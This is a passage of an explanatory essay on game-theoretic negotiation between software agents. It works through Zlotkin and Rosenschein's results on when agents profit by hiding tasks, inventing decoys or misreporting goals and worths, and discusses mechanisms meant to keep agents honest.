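- Hiding can also pay under mixed deals in a modular domain, which fills three more.
- The phantom letter on the two roads pays under pure deals. That map has no loops, so the example covers concave and subadditive domains. The liar never has to produce the letter, so it would do as well with a decoy, and the example fills four entries.
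- A decoy can pay under all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain. It can then also pay under mixed deals, because an all-or-nothing deal is always among the best mixed deals and the agents may settle on it. This fills two entries.

The other four are theorems. In a subadditive domain, hiding a task never benefits an agent under all-or-nothing deals, subject to the condition marked by the dagger (three entries), and a phantom task always risks exposure under mixed deals (two entries, counting all-or-nothing deals). Decoys never benefit an agent under mixed deals in a concave domain (eight entries) or under pure deals in a modular domain (two entries).

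The last theorem shows that inventing a task helps under a pure deal only when the task's cost overlaps with that of a real one. On the two roads, the phantom letter lay beyond the near address, so the agent assigned the phantom letter also got the convenient real job. In a modular domain, no task is on the way to another. Suppose an agent invents a task that costs 5 and that its partner doesn't have. Its declared stand-alone cost rises by 5. If it keeps the task, its declared workload also rises by 5, and the two changes cancel. If the partner takes the task, the liar's real gain is 5 less than its apparent gain.

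### Who gains by hiding

On the ring road, hiding a letter was unprofitable under an all-or-nothing deal because the liar risked having to deliver it on a separate trip. Hiding a task is unprofitable under such a deal for the same reason in any subadditive domain, provided that the liar's declared list costs no more than its partner's.

Write h for the cost of doing the hidden tasks alone. Write Δa for the amount by which the lie lowers the liar's declared stand-alone cost, ΔC for the amount by which it lowers the declared cost of the combined list, and q for the liar's chance of drawing that list after the lie. The formula for the lottery's weight then gives

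change in the liar's expected cost = (1 − q)h − (½ − q)ΔC − ½Δa.

The term (1 − q)h is the expected cost of the extra trip, and the remaining terms are the saving from the shorter declaration. By subadditivity, neither Δa nor ΔC is greater than h. If q is at most a half, the saving is therefore at most (½ − q)h + ½h, which equals (1 − q)h, so the liar cannot gain on average. This condition on q holds whenever the declared list costs no more than the partner's.

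If q is above a half, an agent can gain by hiding tasks, as the postman with letters on three separate roads did. This can happen even if every task costs the same. Suppose connections cost 1 each, agent 1 has faxes for four cities, and agent 2 has faxes for two of the same cities. If both tell the truth, agent 1 does all the work with probability 3/4 and gains 1. If it hides one of the shared faxes, the probability falls to 5/8. Its expected cost is then 5/8 × 4 + 3/8 × 1 = 2.875, so its gain rises to 1.125. The fax domain is modular, so all three entries with a dagger need the same condition. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1993), in *A Domain Theory for Task Oriented Negotiation*, claimed that no lie could be profitable under all-or-nothing deals in a concave domain, and this example is also an exception to that result.

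A liar gains most by hiding a task that its partner also has. Hiding a task that only the liar has lowers the apparent cost of the combined list as well as that of the liar's own. When q is above a half, the lower combined cost reduces the benefit of the lie. In a modular domain, it removes the benefit entirely.

### Why concavity defeats decoys

Under mixed deals in a subadditive domain, each agent receives half of the declared saving. If a is the liar's true stand-alone cost, b is its partner's, and C is the cost of the combined list, a truthful deal gives each agent ½(a + b − C).

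If the liar also declares decoys, they raise both its own declared cost and the declared cost of the combined list. The combined list contains everything on the liar's list, so in a concave domain its cost rises by no more than the liar's own. The declared saving therefore stays the same or grows, and so does the partner's half of it.

The partner's gain is real, because the partner has told the truth and the calculation already includes any decoys the partner might have to carry out. The two agents' real gains can't add up to more than a + b − C, since the real tasks cost at least C however the agents divide them. If the partner gains at least as much as before and the total hasn't grown, the liar gains no more than before.

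If the cost function is not concave, a decoy task can add nothing to the cost of the liar's own task list but a good deal to the cost of the combined list. This reduces the declared saving from cooperation, and the partner loses more than the total reduction, so the liar gains.

### A decoy that pays

For example, on the map with three roads to a junction, Agent 1 has letters for the junction and the three addresses on the long road, so it would walk 6 units alone. Agent 2 has letters for the two addresses on the middle road and would walk 4 alone. One postman can deliver everything in 7 units. If both agents tell the truth, the saving is 3, and each gains 1.5. Agent 1 makes the round with probability 9/14.

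Suppose agent 1 also claims to have a letter for the address on the short road. It would pass that address anyway on its own round, so its stand-alone cost is still 6. The combined round now appears to take 9 units, because the short road has become a detour. The declared saving is only 1, and agent 1's chance of making the round falls to

(9 + 6 − 4) / (2 × 9) = 11/18.

If agent 1 draws the work, it leaves out the detour and walks 7 units. Its expected distance is 11/18 × 7, or about 4.28, so its expected gain rises from 1.5 to 1.72. If agent 2 draws the work, agent 1 quickly writes the missing letter and agent 2 walks the full 9 units. Agent 2's expected gain falls from 1.5 to 0.5.

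Agent 1 gains 0.22 and agent 2 loses 1. The difference of 0.78 is the expected distance walked to deliver a letter that nobody needed to send.

The same map shows how large a penalty the T/P entries might require. If agent 1 couldn't write the letter, the false claim would be a phantom, and with probability 7/18 agent 2 would ask for the letter and expose the lie. If the rest of the deal still goes ahead and agent 1 pays a fine, the expected fine outweighs the lie's gain of 0.22 when the fine is more than 4/7 of a unit of walking. A modest fine is enough here because the chance of exposure is high.

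### Lying without knowing the other list

Zlotkin and Rosenschein state in Theorem 26 that under all-or-nothing deals in a subadditive domain, an agent can construct a decoy that may help it and will never harm it, knowing only that its own tasks cost more than its partner's. The agent claims extra tasks that would add nothing to its stand-alone cost, such as letters for addresses it would pass anyway.

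We can see why by rewriting the liar's chance of drawing the work as

p = ½ + (a − b) / (2C).

If a is greater than b, the fraction is positive, and a higher declared C makes it smaller. Free decoys don't change a and cannot lower C, so p falls or stays the same. The liar skips the decoys, so its real cost when it draws the work doesn't change. Its expected cost therefore cannot rise.

The liar's gain from free decoys is limited because the combined list can't appear to cost more than a + b. At that limit, p equals a / (a + b), and the liar gets that fraction of the real saving instead of half. In the example with three roads, the most agent 1 could get from free decoys is 6/10 × 3 = 1.8, and agent 2 would get nothing.

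Inventing tasks is easier in the database domain, where a decoy request is only a line of text and takes no effort to produce. Suppose agent 1 wants the female employees who earn over $50,000, which takes two operations, and agent 2 wants everyone who earns over $50,000, which takes one. Either agent could produce both lists in two operations, saving one operation in total, or half an operation for each agent. Agent 1 then adds a request for all female employees. Its own requests still take two operations, but the two agents' combined requests appear to take three. Agent 1's chance of doing the work falls from 3/4 to 2/3, its expected cost falls from 1.5 operations to 1⅓, and its gain rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Agent 2's gain drops to zero.

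A decoy has the opposite effect for an agent with the lower-cost list, because the fraction in the formula is then negative. Declaring more tasks can raise a and C, and either change raises the agent's chance of drawing the work. If the agent with a cost of 4 could also make the combined round look like 9 units instead of 7, its gain would fall from 1.5 to 1.28.

The agent whose own tasks cost less can't gain by hiding tasks either, because its declared list would cost even less. Hiding tasks and adding decoys together doesn't help, since the decoys again raise its chance of being assigned the work. So under all-or-nothing deals between two agents in any subadditive domain, only the agent whose own tasks cost more can profit from lying. Hiding tasks may help that agent in all three cost classes, but decoys can help it only where costs aren't concave.

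### Hiding under mixed deals

Mixed deals let the agents divide the tasks into two shares before holding the lottery. This gives a liar another way to avoid the extra trip, because its hidden task may fall into the share it is more likely to receive.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate this on a modular map with six addresses, each on its own road, 1 unit from a central post office. Agent 1 has letters for addresses 1 to 5, and agent 2 has letters for addresses 2 to 6. Working alone, each would walk 10 units, but one postman could deliver everything in 12. If both tell the truth, each gains 4.

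If agent 1 hides its letter for address 2, its stand-alone cost appears to be 8. The combined round still takes 12 units, because agent 2 also has a letter for address 2. The declared saving is 6, so each agent should appear to gain 3. One way to achieve this is to put addresses 1 and 2 in one share and addresses 3 to 6 in the other. Agent 1 takes the small share with probability 3/4 and the large one otherwise, so its declared expected distance is

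3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 8 = 5.

When agent 1 draws the small share, it visits address 2 anyway, so delivering the hidden letter adds no distance. It has to make an extra trip of 2 units only when it draws the large share. Its real expected distance is 5.5, so it gains 4.5 instead of 4. Agent 2's gain falls from 4 to 3.

An all-or-nothing deal would also appear to give each agent 3. Agent 1 would then do everything with probability 5/12 and have to make the extra trip with probability 7/12, so its real gain would be only 3⅚. In this example, agent 1 gains by lying if the deal sends it to address 2 more than half the time.

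Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that the agents might settle on either deal, and that the average of 4.5 and 3⅚ is still above 4. But many other deals tie with these two, such as one where the small share contains addresses 3 and 4. Their definition of a product-maximizing mechanism gives all tied deals the same probability. Agent 1 is then equally likely to be assigned each of the six addresses, and expects to visit two and a half of them. It visits address 2 with probability 5/12, and its gain is again 3⅚. The lie in this example therefore benefits agent 1 only if the choice among tied deals favors it, as it would under a protocol that let agent 1 propose the division. Agent 2 would have no reason to object, because all the tied deals give it the same gain.

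The L in the table is still correct, because in the example with four faxes agent 1 gains on average from hiding one, whichever tied deal is chosen. After hiding the fax, it contacts an average of 2.5 of the four cities. If the tied deals are equally likely, it contacts the hidden city anyway with probability 5/8, and its average gain is 1.125 instead of 1, the same as under the all-or-nothing deal.

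In their 1989 paper, Zlotkin and Rosenschein gave a proof that no undiscoverable lie could benefit the liar if postmen always settled on the all-or-nothing deal, and they conjectured that the same was true of mixed deals in general. Letters on separate roads have the same costs as faxes, so the fax example contradicts both the theorem and the conjecture.

### More than two agents

Yagodnick and Rosenschein extend the analysis to larger groups and reach the same twenty-seven verdicts. For all-or-nothing deals, they also study a different way to set the lottery's weights, using the Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation. If the agents join the group one at a time, each agent's charge is the amount its tasks add to the cost of the tasks already there. An agent's chance of doing everything is its average charge over all possible orders, divided by the cost of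 the combined list.

With two agents, the Shapley rule gives the same weights as the product rule. Agent 1 is charged c(T₁) if it comes first and c(T₁ ∪ T₂) − c(T₂) if it comes second, and the average of the two is its expected cost under the product rule. Yagodnick and Rosenschein's theorem that hiding never benefits an agent under the Shapley rule therefore has the same exception as the two-agent version. In larger groups, the two rules can give different weights.

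Decoys are harder to plan in a larger group because the effect of a decoy depends on what it adds to the cost of every possible subgroup. An agent that knows only that its list is the most expensive no longer has a simple way to lie safely. Yagodnick and Rosenschein find many examples in which a decoy helps the liar and many in which it does harm. They also prove that an agent can't gain from decoys when the encounter is "concave at" that agent, even if the domain as a whole isn't concave. Designers who can't guarantee concave costs everywhere may still be able to rule out decoys by particular agents.

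## State-oriented domains: misreporting what one wants

In a state-oriented domain, another agent may achieve an undeclared goal without knowing that it exists, so a liar may get what it hid without doing any work for it. This differs from the weighted lottery, where Ana's agent hid a child and Ana had to make the extra trip herself whenever Ben drew the school run, because Ben could not take a child he had never heard of. In *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation*, Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1991) found that agents rearranging blocks on a table could profit by hiding goals that others would achieve unknowingly.

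### States, plans and side effects

A state-oriented domain consists of a set of possible world states, a list of agents, a set of joint plans and a cost function. A joint plan is a schedule of the agents' actions that takes the world from one state to another. Each agent's part in the plan is its role, and the cost function assigns a cost to every role.

An encounter specifies the world's initial state and a goal for each agent. A goal is the set of final states that the agent would accept, written G₁ for the first agent and G₂ for the second. An agent cannot partly achieve its goal. The set of acceptable states must be fixed in advance, so "stop the other agent from getting what it wants, whatever that is" does not count as a goal until the other agent's goal is known.

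Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate the definition with a couple who share one car. Either can strand the other by driving off. On a working day, both can get to work if the husband drops his wife off and drives on, but his trip is then longer than if he had driven alone.

A man wants to do carpentry in the garage at the weekend, and his partner wants to drive to a baseball game. The car is in the garage, so he would have to move it if she stayed at home, but she will clear the garage for him when she drives to the game. If software agents were negotiating the couple's weekend chores, his agent would not need to mention the carpentry.

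Both stories depend on side effects, which are changes that an agent's actions make to the world beyond its own goal. A side effect can block another agent's plan or do part of that agent's work. Side effects appear whenever agents share something limited, such as a warehouse with room for only a few containers or a communications line that can carry only two users at a time.

### Cooperation, compromise and conflict

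In a state-oriented domain, a pure deal is a joint plan that ends in a state satisfying both goals. A mixed deal adds a lottery that decides which agent plays which role. An agent's gain is again the cost of achieving its goal alone minus its expected cost under the deal.

An acceptable mixed deal exists only if some joint plan meets two conditions. First, the total cost of its roles must not exceed the sum of the two stand-alone costs, since a lottery does not reduce the total. Second, the less costly role must not cost more than the lower stand-alone cost, because no lottery can bring an agent's expected cost below the cost of that role. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that these conditions are also sufficient.

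Task-oriented domains always meet these conditions, but state-oriented domains may not. The examples come from a "slotted blocks" world, where blocks stand in a few numbered slots on a table, singly or in stacks. An agent can hold only one block at a time. It can pick up the top block in a slot or put down the block it is holding, and each operation costs 1.

In a cooperative encounter, both agents do better together than either would do alone. Suppose a white block is in slot 1, a black block is in slot 2 and slot 3 is empty. Agent 1 wants the white block alone in slot 2, and agent 2 wants the black block alone in slot 1. Either agent would need four operations by itself, since it would first have to move the other block out of the way. Together, they can lift both blocks at once and swap them, using two operations each.

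In a compromise encounter, the agents can satisfy both goals, but each would do better alone. Suppose slot 3 holds two gray blocks, and the agents now want their blocks in the same slots as before but not directly on the table. Agent 1 alone could put the white block on the black one in two operations, and agent 2 alone could put the black block on the white one in two. Satisfying both goals takes eight operations, because each colored block needs a gray one underneath it. No deal is acceptable if each agent compares its share of the work with what it would have to do alone. They may still agree if each compares its share with the worth of its goal, meaning the most operations it would perform to achieve that goal. Here the two worths would have to add up to at least 8, and neither could be below 2.

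An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other. In a conflict encounter, no mixed deal is acceptable to both agents. This can happen because their goals contradict each other, as when one wants the white block on the black one and the other wants the black block on the white one, or because a state that satisfies both would take too much work to reach.

### A goal that the other agent achieves

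The main example of a profitable lie comes from a cooperative encounter. A black block is in slot 1, a white block is in slot 2, and two gray blocks are stacked in slot 3. Agent 1 wants the black block on a gray block in slot 2, and Agent 2 wants the white block on a gray block in slot 1. In both cases, the gray block must be directly on the table.

Either agent would need eight operations to achieve its goal alone, because it would have to move one block out of the way twice. Together, they can achieve both goals with eight operations in total. One agent lifts the black block and holds it. The other puts a gray block in slot 1, the white block on top of it and the second gray block in slot 2. The first agent then puts the black block on the gray block in slot 2. The first role takes two operations and the second takes six. If both agents tell the truth, they toss a fair coin for the roles,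 so each expects to perform four operations, a gain of four over working alone.

Suppose agent 1 instead claims to want the black block on any other block in slot 2. It could achieve this looser goal alone in two operations, by putting the black block on the white one, so it can refuse any deal that gives it more than 2 units of work. Agent 2 still needs the white block on a gray one in slot 1, so only the other gray block can go under the black one. The only final state that satisfies both declarations is the one agent 1 actually wanted. Agent 1 does 2 units of work and agent 2 does 6, so agent 1 really gains 6 and agent 2 gains 2.

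Agent 1 has relaxed its goal by adding states that it would not accept. This resembles hiding a task, but agent 1 has nothing left to do afterwards, because agent 2 places the gray block for its own reasons.

Write a for the liar's declared stand-alone cost, b for its partner's and T for the total cost of the joint plan. If the lottery can divide the declared saving equally, the liar's expected cost has the same form as under an all-or-nothing deal:

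½(a − b + T).

Lowering *a* therefore saves the liar work, and here the liar has no hidden task to do in return. A lottery that picked one agent to do all the work would not restore the deterrent, because the final state would satisfy agent 1's real goal whoever did the work.

Agent 1 can also invent a goal. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, it claims to want slot 3 empty and nothing on top of the black block. It could achieve this alone in four operations by moving both gray blocks onto the white one. The formula then gives it an expected cost of ½(4 − 8 + 8) = 2, so it again takes the lighter role. This claim is less extreme than the looser goal, which made agent 1 appear to gain nothing from the deal. If agent 1 had declared a goal that cost less than 2, the agents could not have reached a deal.

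| What agent 1 declares | Apparent stand-alone cost | Agent 1's gain | Agent 2's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Black block on any other block in slot 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Slot 3 empty, nothing on the black block | 4 | 6, if the plan also achieves its real goal | 2 |

The condition in the last row is needed because the invented goal is riskier than Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest. They write that it forces the agents into the same deal as before, but another plan would satisfy both declarations with the same division of work. Agent 2 could put the second gray block on top of the white one, and agent 1 could put the black block directly on the table in slot 2. Agent 1 would then miss its real goal. The lie is safe only if agent 1 can choose among plans that require the same work, for example by proposing one itself, which agent 2 would have no reason to reject.

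### Lying when the goals conflict

Agents with conflicting goals can toss a coin to decide which of them will achieve its goal. If the winner then does all the work alone, a lie about how much the goal is worth does not affect the coin. Suppose agent 1 wins with probability q, its goal is worth w₁ to it and costs c₁ to achieve, and agent 2's figures are w₂ and c₂. The product of their gains is

q(1 − q)(w₁ − c₁)(w₂ − c₂),

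which is largest when q is a half, whatever the other numbers are. Cooperation makes the coin sensitive to what the agents declare, because both agents then do some work even if they lose.

In a semi-cooperative deal, the agents work together up to an agreed point and then toss a coin to decide which of them continues alone to its own goal. In one example, agent 1 wants a black block moved from slot 2 to slot 1, and agent 2 wants it moved to slot 3. Both also want to swap two blocks stacked in slot 4. Either agent would need ten operations alone, and each goal is worth 10. If they swap the stacked blocks together, each does 2 units of work, and the winner of a fair coin toss then needs two more operations to move the black block. Each expects to gain ½ × (10 − 2) − 2 = 2.

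Agent 1 can exploit the goal that they share by claiming not to care which slot the reversed stack ends up in. It could then reverse the stack alone in four operations, so its stand-alone cost appears to be 6 instead of 10. If the agents treat this figure as the worth of its goal, agent 1 appears to need a better chance of winning to make the shared work worthwhile. The product of the declared gains is largest when agent 1 wins with probability 5/8. Its real gain is then 5/8 × 8 − 2 = 3, and agent 2's is 1. (Zlotkin and Rosenschein give agent 1 a gain of 2 4/7. Their text puts the declared cost at 6, but their calculation uses 8, and they set the coin to equalize the declared gains instead of maximizing their product.)

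An agent can gain by lying even if the two goals have nothing in common. Suppose agent 1 wants to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 2 and leave the stack in slot 1 alone, while agent 2 wants the opposite. Each would need eight operations alone, and each goal is worth 8. Together they can reverse either stack with two operations each. They can therefore use a multi-plan deal, in which a coin toss decides which goal they both work on. Each does 2 units of work whoever wins, so its gain is its chance of winning times 8, minus 2. With a fair coin, each gains 2.

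Agent 1 now claims that it would be equally happy with a white block standing alone in slot 2. It could achieve this by itself in six operations, so its goal appears to be worth only 6. But two agents working together can reverse the stack, agent 1's real goal, with less work than the alternative would take. So if agent 1 wins the toss, they reverse the stack. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call the invented alternative an interference decoy.

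To equalize the declared gains, the agents give agent 1 a 4/7 chance of winning. Both then appear to gain 1 3/7:

agent 1: 4/7 × 6 − 2 = 1 3/7

agent 2: 3/7 × 8 − 2 = 1 3/7.

Agent 1's goal is really worth 8, so its real gain is 4/7 × 8 − 2 = 2 4/7. Agent 2 loses as much as agent 1 gains.

Equal gains do not quite maximize the product here. Raising agent 1's chance of winning by one percentage point appears to give it 0.06 units and take 0.08 from agent 2, so the product rule favors agent 2 slightly. The rule sets agent 1's chance at 13/24, which gives agent 1 a real gain of 2⅓ and agent 2 a gain of 1⅔. The liar still benefits, but by about half as much as in the published example.

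### What the liar has to know

All of these lies meet two conditions. First, the declared goal would take the liar less work to achieve alone than its real one, which improves its position in the bargaining. Second, the plan the agents carry out for the liar still ends in a state that satisfies its real goal. The declared and real goals must therefore have at least one state in common, but Zlotkin and Rosenschein note that this isn't enough, since the agents might agree on a state that satisfies the declared goal but not the real one.

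The second condition fails if an agent can reach its goal only through its own part of the plan. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies vehicles and drones that ask a central system for routes that won't collide. The paper assumes that no agent misreports its destination, because a route to the wrong place would be worthless to it and no other agent's movements could carry it to the right one. The agents can still lie about how much they value arriving and how much they would lose from a delay.

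Where side effects are possible, a liar has to predict which state the agents will agree on, and this depends on the other agent's goal. Suppose agent 2 in the main example had wanted the white block to stay on the table in slot 2. If agent 1 had declared its looser goal, the plan that satisfied both agents with the least work would have been to put the black block on the white one, and agent 1 would have committed itself to a plan that missed its real goal. By contrast, under an all-or-nothing deal, a postman whose list takes more work to deliver can add decoy letters that require no extra work, without knowing anything else about its partner's letters.

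The liar does not need to know the other agent's goal exactly. A looser or invented goal is safe if every state that satisfies both it and G₂ also satisfies the liar's real goal. An agent that is unsure of this has to weigh the odds. Suppose the truth would give it a gain of 4 whatever its partner wanted, while a lie would give it 6 if it had guessed its partner's goal correctly. A wrong guess would leave it with 2 units of work done and its goal unachieved. If r is the chance of a correct guess, its expected gain from lying is

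6r − 2(1 − r),

which is more than 4 only if r is greater than ¾.

An agent may often be able to guess that well. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point out that two cars approaching an intersection can infer each other's destinations from the lanes they are in. (They treat the case where the goals are public but their worth is private as a separate problem.)

### Whether any rules could keep agents honest

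Zlotkin and Rosenschein write that they are "unable to construct" an incentive-compatible mechanism for state-oriented domains in which agents don't know each other's goals, but they do not claim that none exists. Their examples show that the product-maximizing mechanisms fail, but other rules might do better.

Some rules remove the incentive to lie. If a fair coin decides which agent may act and the winner pursues its goal alone, neither agent gains by misreporting what it wants. But the agents also lose the savings from cooperating. In the main example, the winner would do 8 units of work for a goal worth 8, so each agent would gain nothing instead of 4.

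The same example shows that, if every deal has to achieve both declared goals, no rules can guarantee both honesty and agreement. Suppose the rules always produce a deal when an acceptable one exists, and never give an agent more expected work than it would have alone. If agent 1 declares the looser goal, it still achieves its real goal and its expected work is at most 2 units, so it gains at least 6. To keep it honest, the rules must let it gain at least 6 by telling the truth. Agent 2 can also gain at least 6 by claiming to want the white block on any other block in slot 1, so the rules must give it at least 6 for honesty too. But the agents would do a total of 16 units of work alone and 8 under the joint plan, so they have a gain of only 8 to share, less than the 12 needed to keep both honest.

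This is an impossibility result, although Zlotkin and Rosenschein do not draw that conclusion from their example. It applies to lotteries as well as fixed plans and does not depend on Nash's product. It does not rule out deals that involve money or that sometimes leave a declared goal unachieved.

Van der Krogt, de Weerdt and Zhang, in *Of Mechanism Design and Multiagent Planning*, reach a broader negative result by a different argument. In their model, each agent privately knows its goals, how much it values them, what actions it can take and what those actions cost. They apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that, without payments, truth-telling can be a dominant strategy only if the rules are dictatorial, meaning that one particular agent always gets the plan it likes best.

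Zlotkin and Rosenschein require telling the truth to be an agent's best strategy only when its partner is honest, which is a weaker condition than being a dominant strategy. The difference matters little here, because if telling the truth is best against an honest partner with any possible goal, it is also best against any goal that a dishonest partner might declare.

More importantly, the theorem allows agents to rank the possible plans in any order, while agents in a state-oriented domain care only about whether they achieve their goals and how much work they do. A rule might be truthful for these agents even if it would fail for agents with arbitrary preferences. For example, every task-oriented domain is also state-oriented, and in concave task-oriented domains a mixed deal removes the incentive to invent tasks. The theorem also applies to rules that choose a definite plan, whereas Zlotkin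 and Rosenschein allow lotteries. It therefore does not completely settle their question.

Payments can give agents a reason to report their goals honestly. Van der Krogt and colleagues use the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves scheme, which selects the plan with the highest total declared value. It then pays each agent the declared value of the plan to the others, minus an amount that the agent's own report can't affect. Each agent therefore does best when the total value is highest, and declaring a false goal can't raise that total. In the main example, agent 1 would gain nothing by declaring the looser goal, because the agents would still do 8 units of work in total. Nissim and Brafman's *Cost-Optimal Planning by Self-Interested Agents* also uses mechanism design to help selfish agents find cost-optimal plans.

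The payments give agents a new way to gain by exaggerating their abilities. An agent can claim it can perform a free action that would help the others achieve their goals, collect a payment for the promised benefit, and then fail to act. Van der Krogt and colleagues prevent this by requiring each agent to pay a deposit equal to the total declared value of everyone's goals. An agent gets its deposit back unless its part of the plan fails because of something it declared. They prove that telling the truth is then a dominant strategy if the planner always finds the best plan.

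Finding the best plan can take too long, and a planner that looks only for a reasonably good one may bring back the incentive to lie, because an agent might use a false report to steer it towards a better plan. Van der Krogt and colleagues avoid this problem in a blocks world with unlimited table space, where the agents' goals are compatible and worth more than they cost. The planner moves every block that is out of place or in the way onto the table, then builds the stacks that the agents want. It runs quickly and always chooses the best plan from a set that the agents' reports can't change. If the goals are the only private information, no agent gains by misreporting them.

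## Worth-oriented domains: misreporting how much it matters

Two agents may know each other's goals without knowing how much each goal is worth to the other. A goal's worth is the most an agent would give up to achieve it. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's example, two agents approach a narrow bridge from opposite ends. Each can see that the other wants to cross, but how long the other would wait is private information.

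### Two agents at a bridge

Suppose the bridge holds one agent at a time and takes 2 minutes to cross. The agent that goes first spends 2 minutes, and the other spends 4, including the wait. Each would spend up to 5 minutes to get across. If both declare this limit truthfully, they toss a fair coin to decide who goes first, so each spends 3 minutes on average and gains 2.

Write v₁ and v₂ for the declared worths and T for the total cost of the joint plan, which is 6 minutes here. As in the blocks world, but with declared worths in place of stand-alone costs, agent 1's expected cost is

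½(v₁ − v₂ + T),

as long as a lottery over the two roles can produce that figure. Each minute that agent 1 takes off its declared worth therefore saves it half a minute. If it declares 4 instead of 5, it goes first with probability 3/4 and gains 2.5 minutes, while agent 2 gains 1.5. If it declares 3, it always goes first.

Agent 2 has the same reason to understate its worth. If both declare 2.5, they appear willing to spend only 5 minutes between them on a plan that takes 6. No deal looks acceptable, so neither crosses, although together they would have spent up to 10 minutes. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a free-rider problem. Each agent wants the other to do more of the work, and both lose if that prevents an agreement.

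### Strict and tolerant mechanisms

*Negotiation with incomplete information about worth* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1993) proposes two ways to limit the damage from misreporting. Under both, the agents know each other's goals and stand-alone costs, and they declare their worths simultaneously. If each agent declares a worth at least as high as its stand-alone cost, they bargain as usual, using the declared worths. If only one does, that agent chooses between making the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer and achieving its own goal alone.

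When both agents declare worths below their stand-alone costs, the strict mechanism ends the negotiation and both get nothing. The tolerant mechanism still lets them bargain, because goals that aren't worth their cost to either agent working alone may be worth it when the two work together.

What should an agent declare? Write wᵢ for agent i's true worth, cᵢ for its stand-alone cost and M for the cost of the lightest role in any joint plan with the lowest total cost. If cooperation can make both agents better off than working alone, Zlotkin and Rosenschein recommend declaring

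min(wᵢ, max(cᵢ, M)).

The agent declares just enough to make a deal possible. Two declarations of cᵢ cover the total cost of the plan, and a declaration of at least M lets the agent take the lightest role. It never declares more than wᵢ, because that could commit it to a deal that costs more than its goal is worth.

In the earlier example where two agents wanted the black and white blocks on gray ones, each agent needed 8 units of work to reach its goal alone, and the joint plan had one role that took 2 units and another that took 6. Suppose the goals are worth 12 to agent 1 and 9 to agent 2. If both declared these worths, agent 1 would do 5.5 units of work on average and agent 2 would do 2.5. Under the recommended strategy, both declare 8 and each does 4 units on average.

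An agent that declares less than 8 gives the other agent the right to decide. If agent 1 declares 7, agent 2 can offer it the role that costs 6, and agent 1 will accept because its goal is worth 12. It then does more work than if it had declared 8. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that the strategy is stable in this case.

That conclusion depends on agent 2's offer, which their rules leave open. Suppose agent 1 declares 3 and agent 2 believes it. Agent 2's best acceptable offer is a lottery with an expected cost of 3 for agent 1 and 5 for itself, which is still less than its cost of 8 alone. Agent 1 then does 3 units of work on average instead of 4. Agent 2 also has a reason to believe the low figure, because an agent that follows the recommended strategy declares less than its stand-alone cost only when its goal really is worth that little. To deter the lie, agent 2 has to risk a tougher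 offer or go ahead alone at a cost of 8.

### Stability against efficiency

Now suppose the same goals are worth only 6 to agent 1 and 5 to agent 2. Achieving either goal alone costs 8, which is more than it is worth, but a joint plan achieves both for 8, and together they are worth 11. Under the recommended strategy, both agents declare their true worths. Each declared worth is below the stand-alone cost, so under the strict mechanism the agents do nothing and miss a joint gain of 3.

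Under the tolerant mechanism, the agents reach a deal and each gains 1.5. But agent 2 could do better by declaring a worth of 2 (T − w₁). The declared worths would then add up to exactly 8, so agent 2 would take the lightest role and gain 3, while agent 1 would do 6 units of work and gain nothing. If agent 1 also misreported in this way, declaring 3, the declarations would add up to only 5 and there would be no deal.

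Zlotkin and Rosenschein expect few agents to depart from the recommended strategy, even though it is not an equilibrium, because an agent needs to know a lot to exploit the tolerant mechanism safely. For example, if agent 2 declares 2 and agent 1's goal turns out to be worth 5.9, there is no deal.

They sum up the strict mechanism as more stable and the tolerant one as more efficient, but the two differ in only one of the nine cases they examine, the one where neither agent would find its goal worth achieving alone. In six of the other cases, they find that the recommended declarations are stable and waste nothing under either mechanism.

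In the remaining two cases, both mechanisms fail to reach a worthwhile deal. In one, an agent would have to do more work than it would alone, and even the lightest role takes more effort than its goal is worth. The agents end in conflict, although letting one of them achieve its goal would have been better than doing nothing.

The other failure can happen at the bridge. There, both agents together need more time than they would need separately, so each has to concede something. Zlotkin and Rosenschein recommend that each agent add half the shortfall to its stand-alone cost, unless this exceeds its true worth:

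min(wᵢ, cᵢ + ½(T − c₁ − c₂)).

With stand-alone costs of 2 minutes and a total of 6, each agent declares 3. Neither can then declare less without losing the deal. But suppose crossing is worth 5 minutes to agent 1 and 2.5 to agent 2. Their declarations of 3 and 2.5 add up to 5.5, which is less than 6, so neither crosses. Agent 1 would have declared 3.5 if it had known agent 2 would declare 2.5. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that letting the agents toss a coin over whose goal to pursue would fix both cases, but they do not prove it.

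They also contradict themselves about whether these rules keep agents honest. Before introducing the mechanisms, and again in their conclusions, they write that they can construct an incentive-compatible one for unknown worths. But at the end of the analysis, they write that the mechanism is "not incentive compatible", because agents have no incentive to declare their true worths. The analysis supports the second statement, since it shows that an agent with a worth of 12 should declare 8.

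By the revelation principle, if the rules applied the recommended formula for each agent, the first statement would be true wherever the strategy was stable, but the failures would remain.

### From goals to degrees of value

So far each agent has had a single figure for its goal and no interest in any other result. In a worth-oriented domain, an agent can value a partial result. The domain has the same parts as a state-oriented one, but an encounter gives each agent a worth function Wᵢ instead of a goal, and this function assigns a number to every possible final state. If a plan ends in state f, then

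agent i's utility = Wᵢ(f) − the cost of agent i's role.

When a deal includes a lottery, the agent takes the average.

Martha Pollack introduced the Tileworld, and Zlotkin and Rosenschein adapted it for several agents, so a filled hole may have value for one or more of them. Suppose there are two agents, two tiles and three holes. Hole A is worth 8 to agent 1 alone, hole C is worth 8 to agent 2 alone, and hole B is worth 2 to each. Pushing a tile into any hole costs 1.

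| Holes filled | Worth to agent 1 | Worth to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 10 | 2 |
| A and C | 8 | 8 |
| B and C | 2 | 10 |

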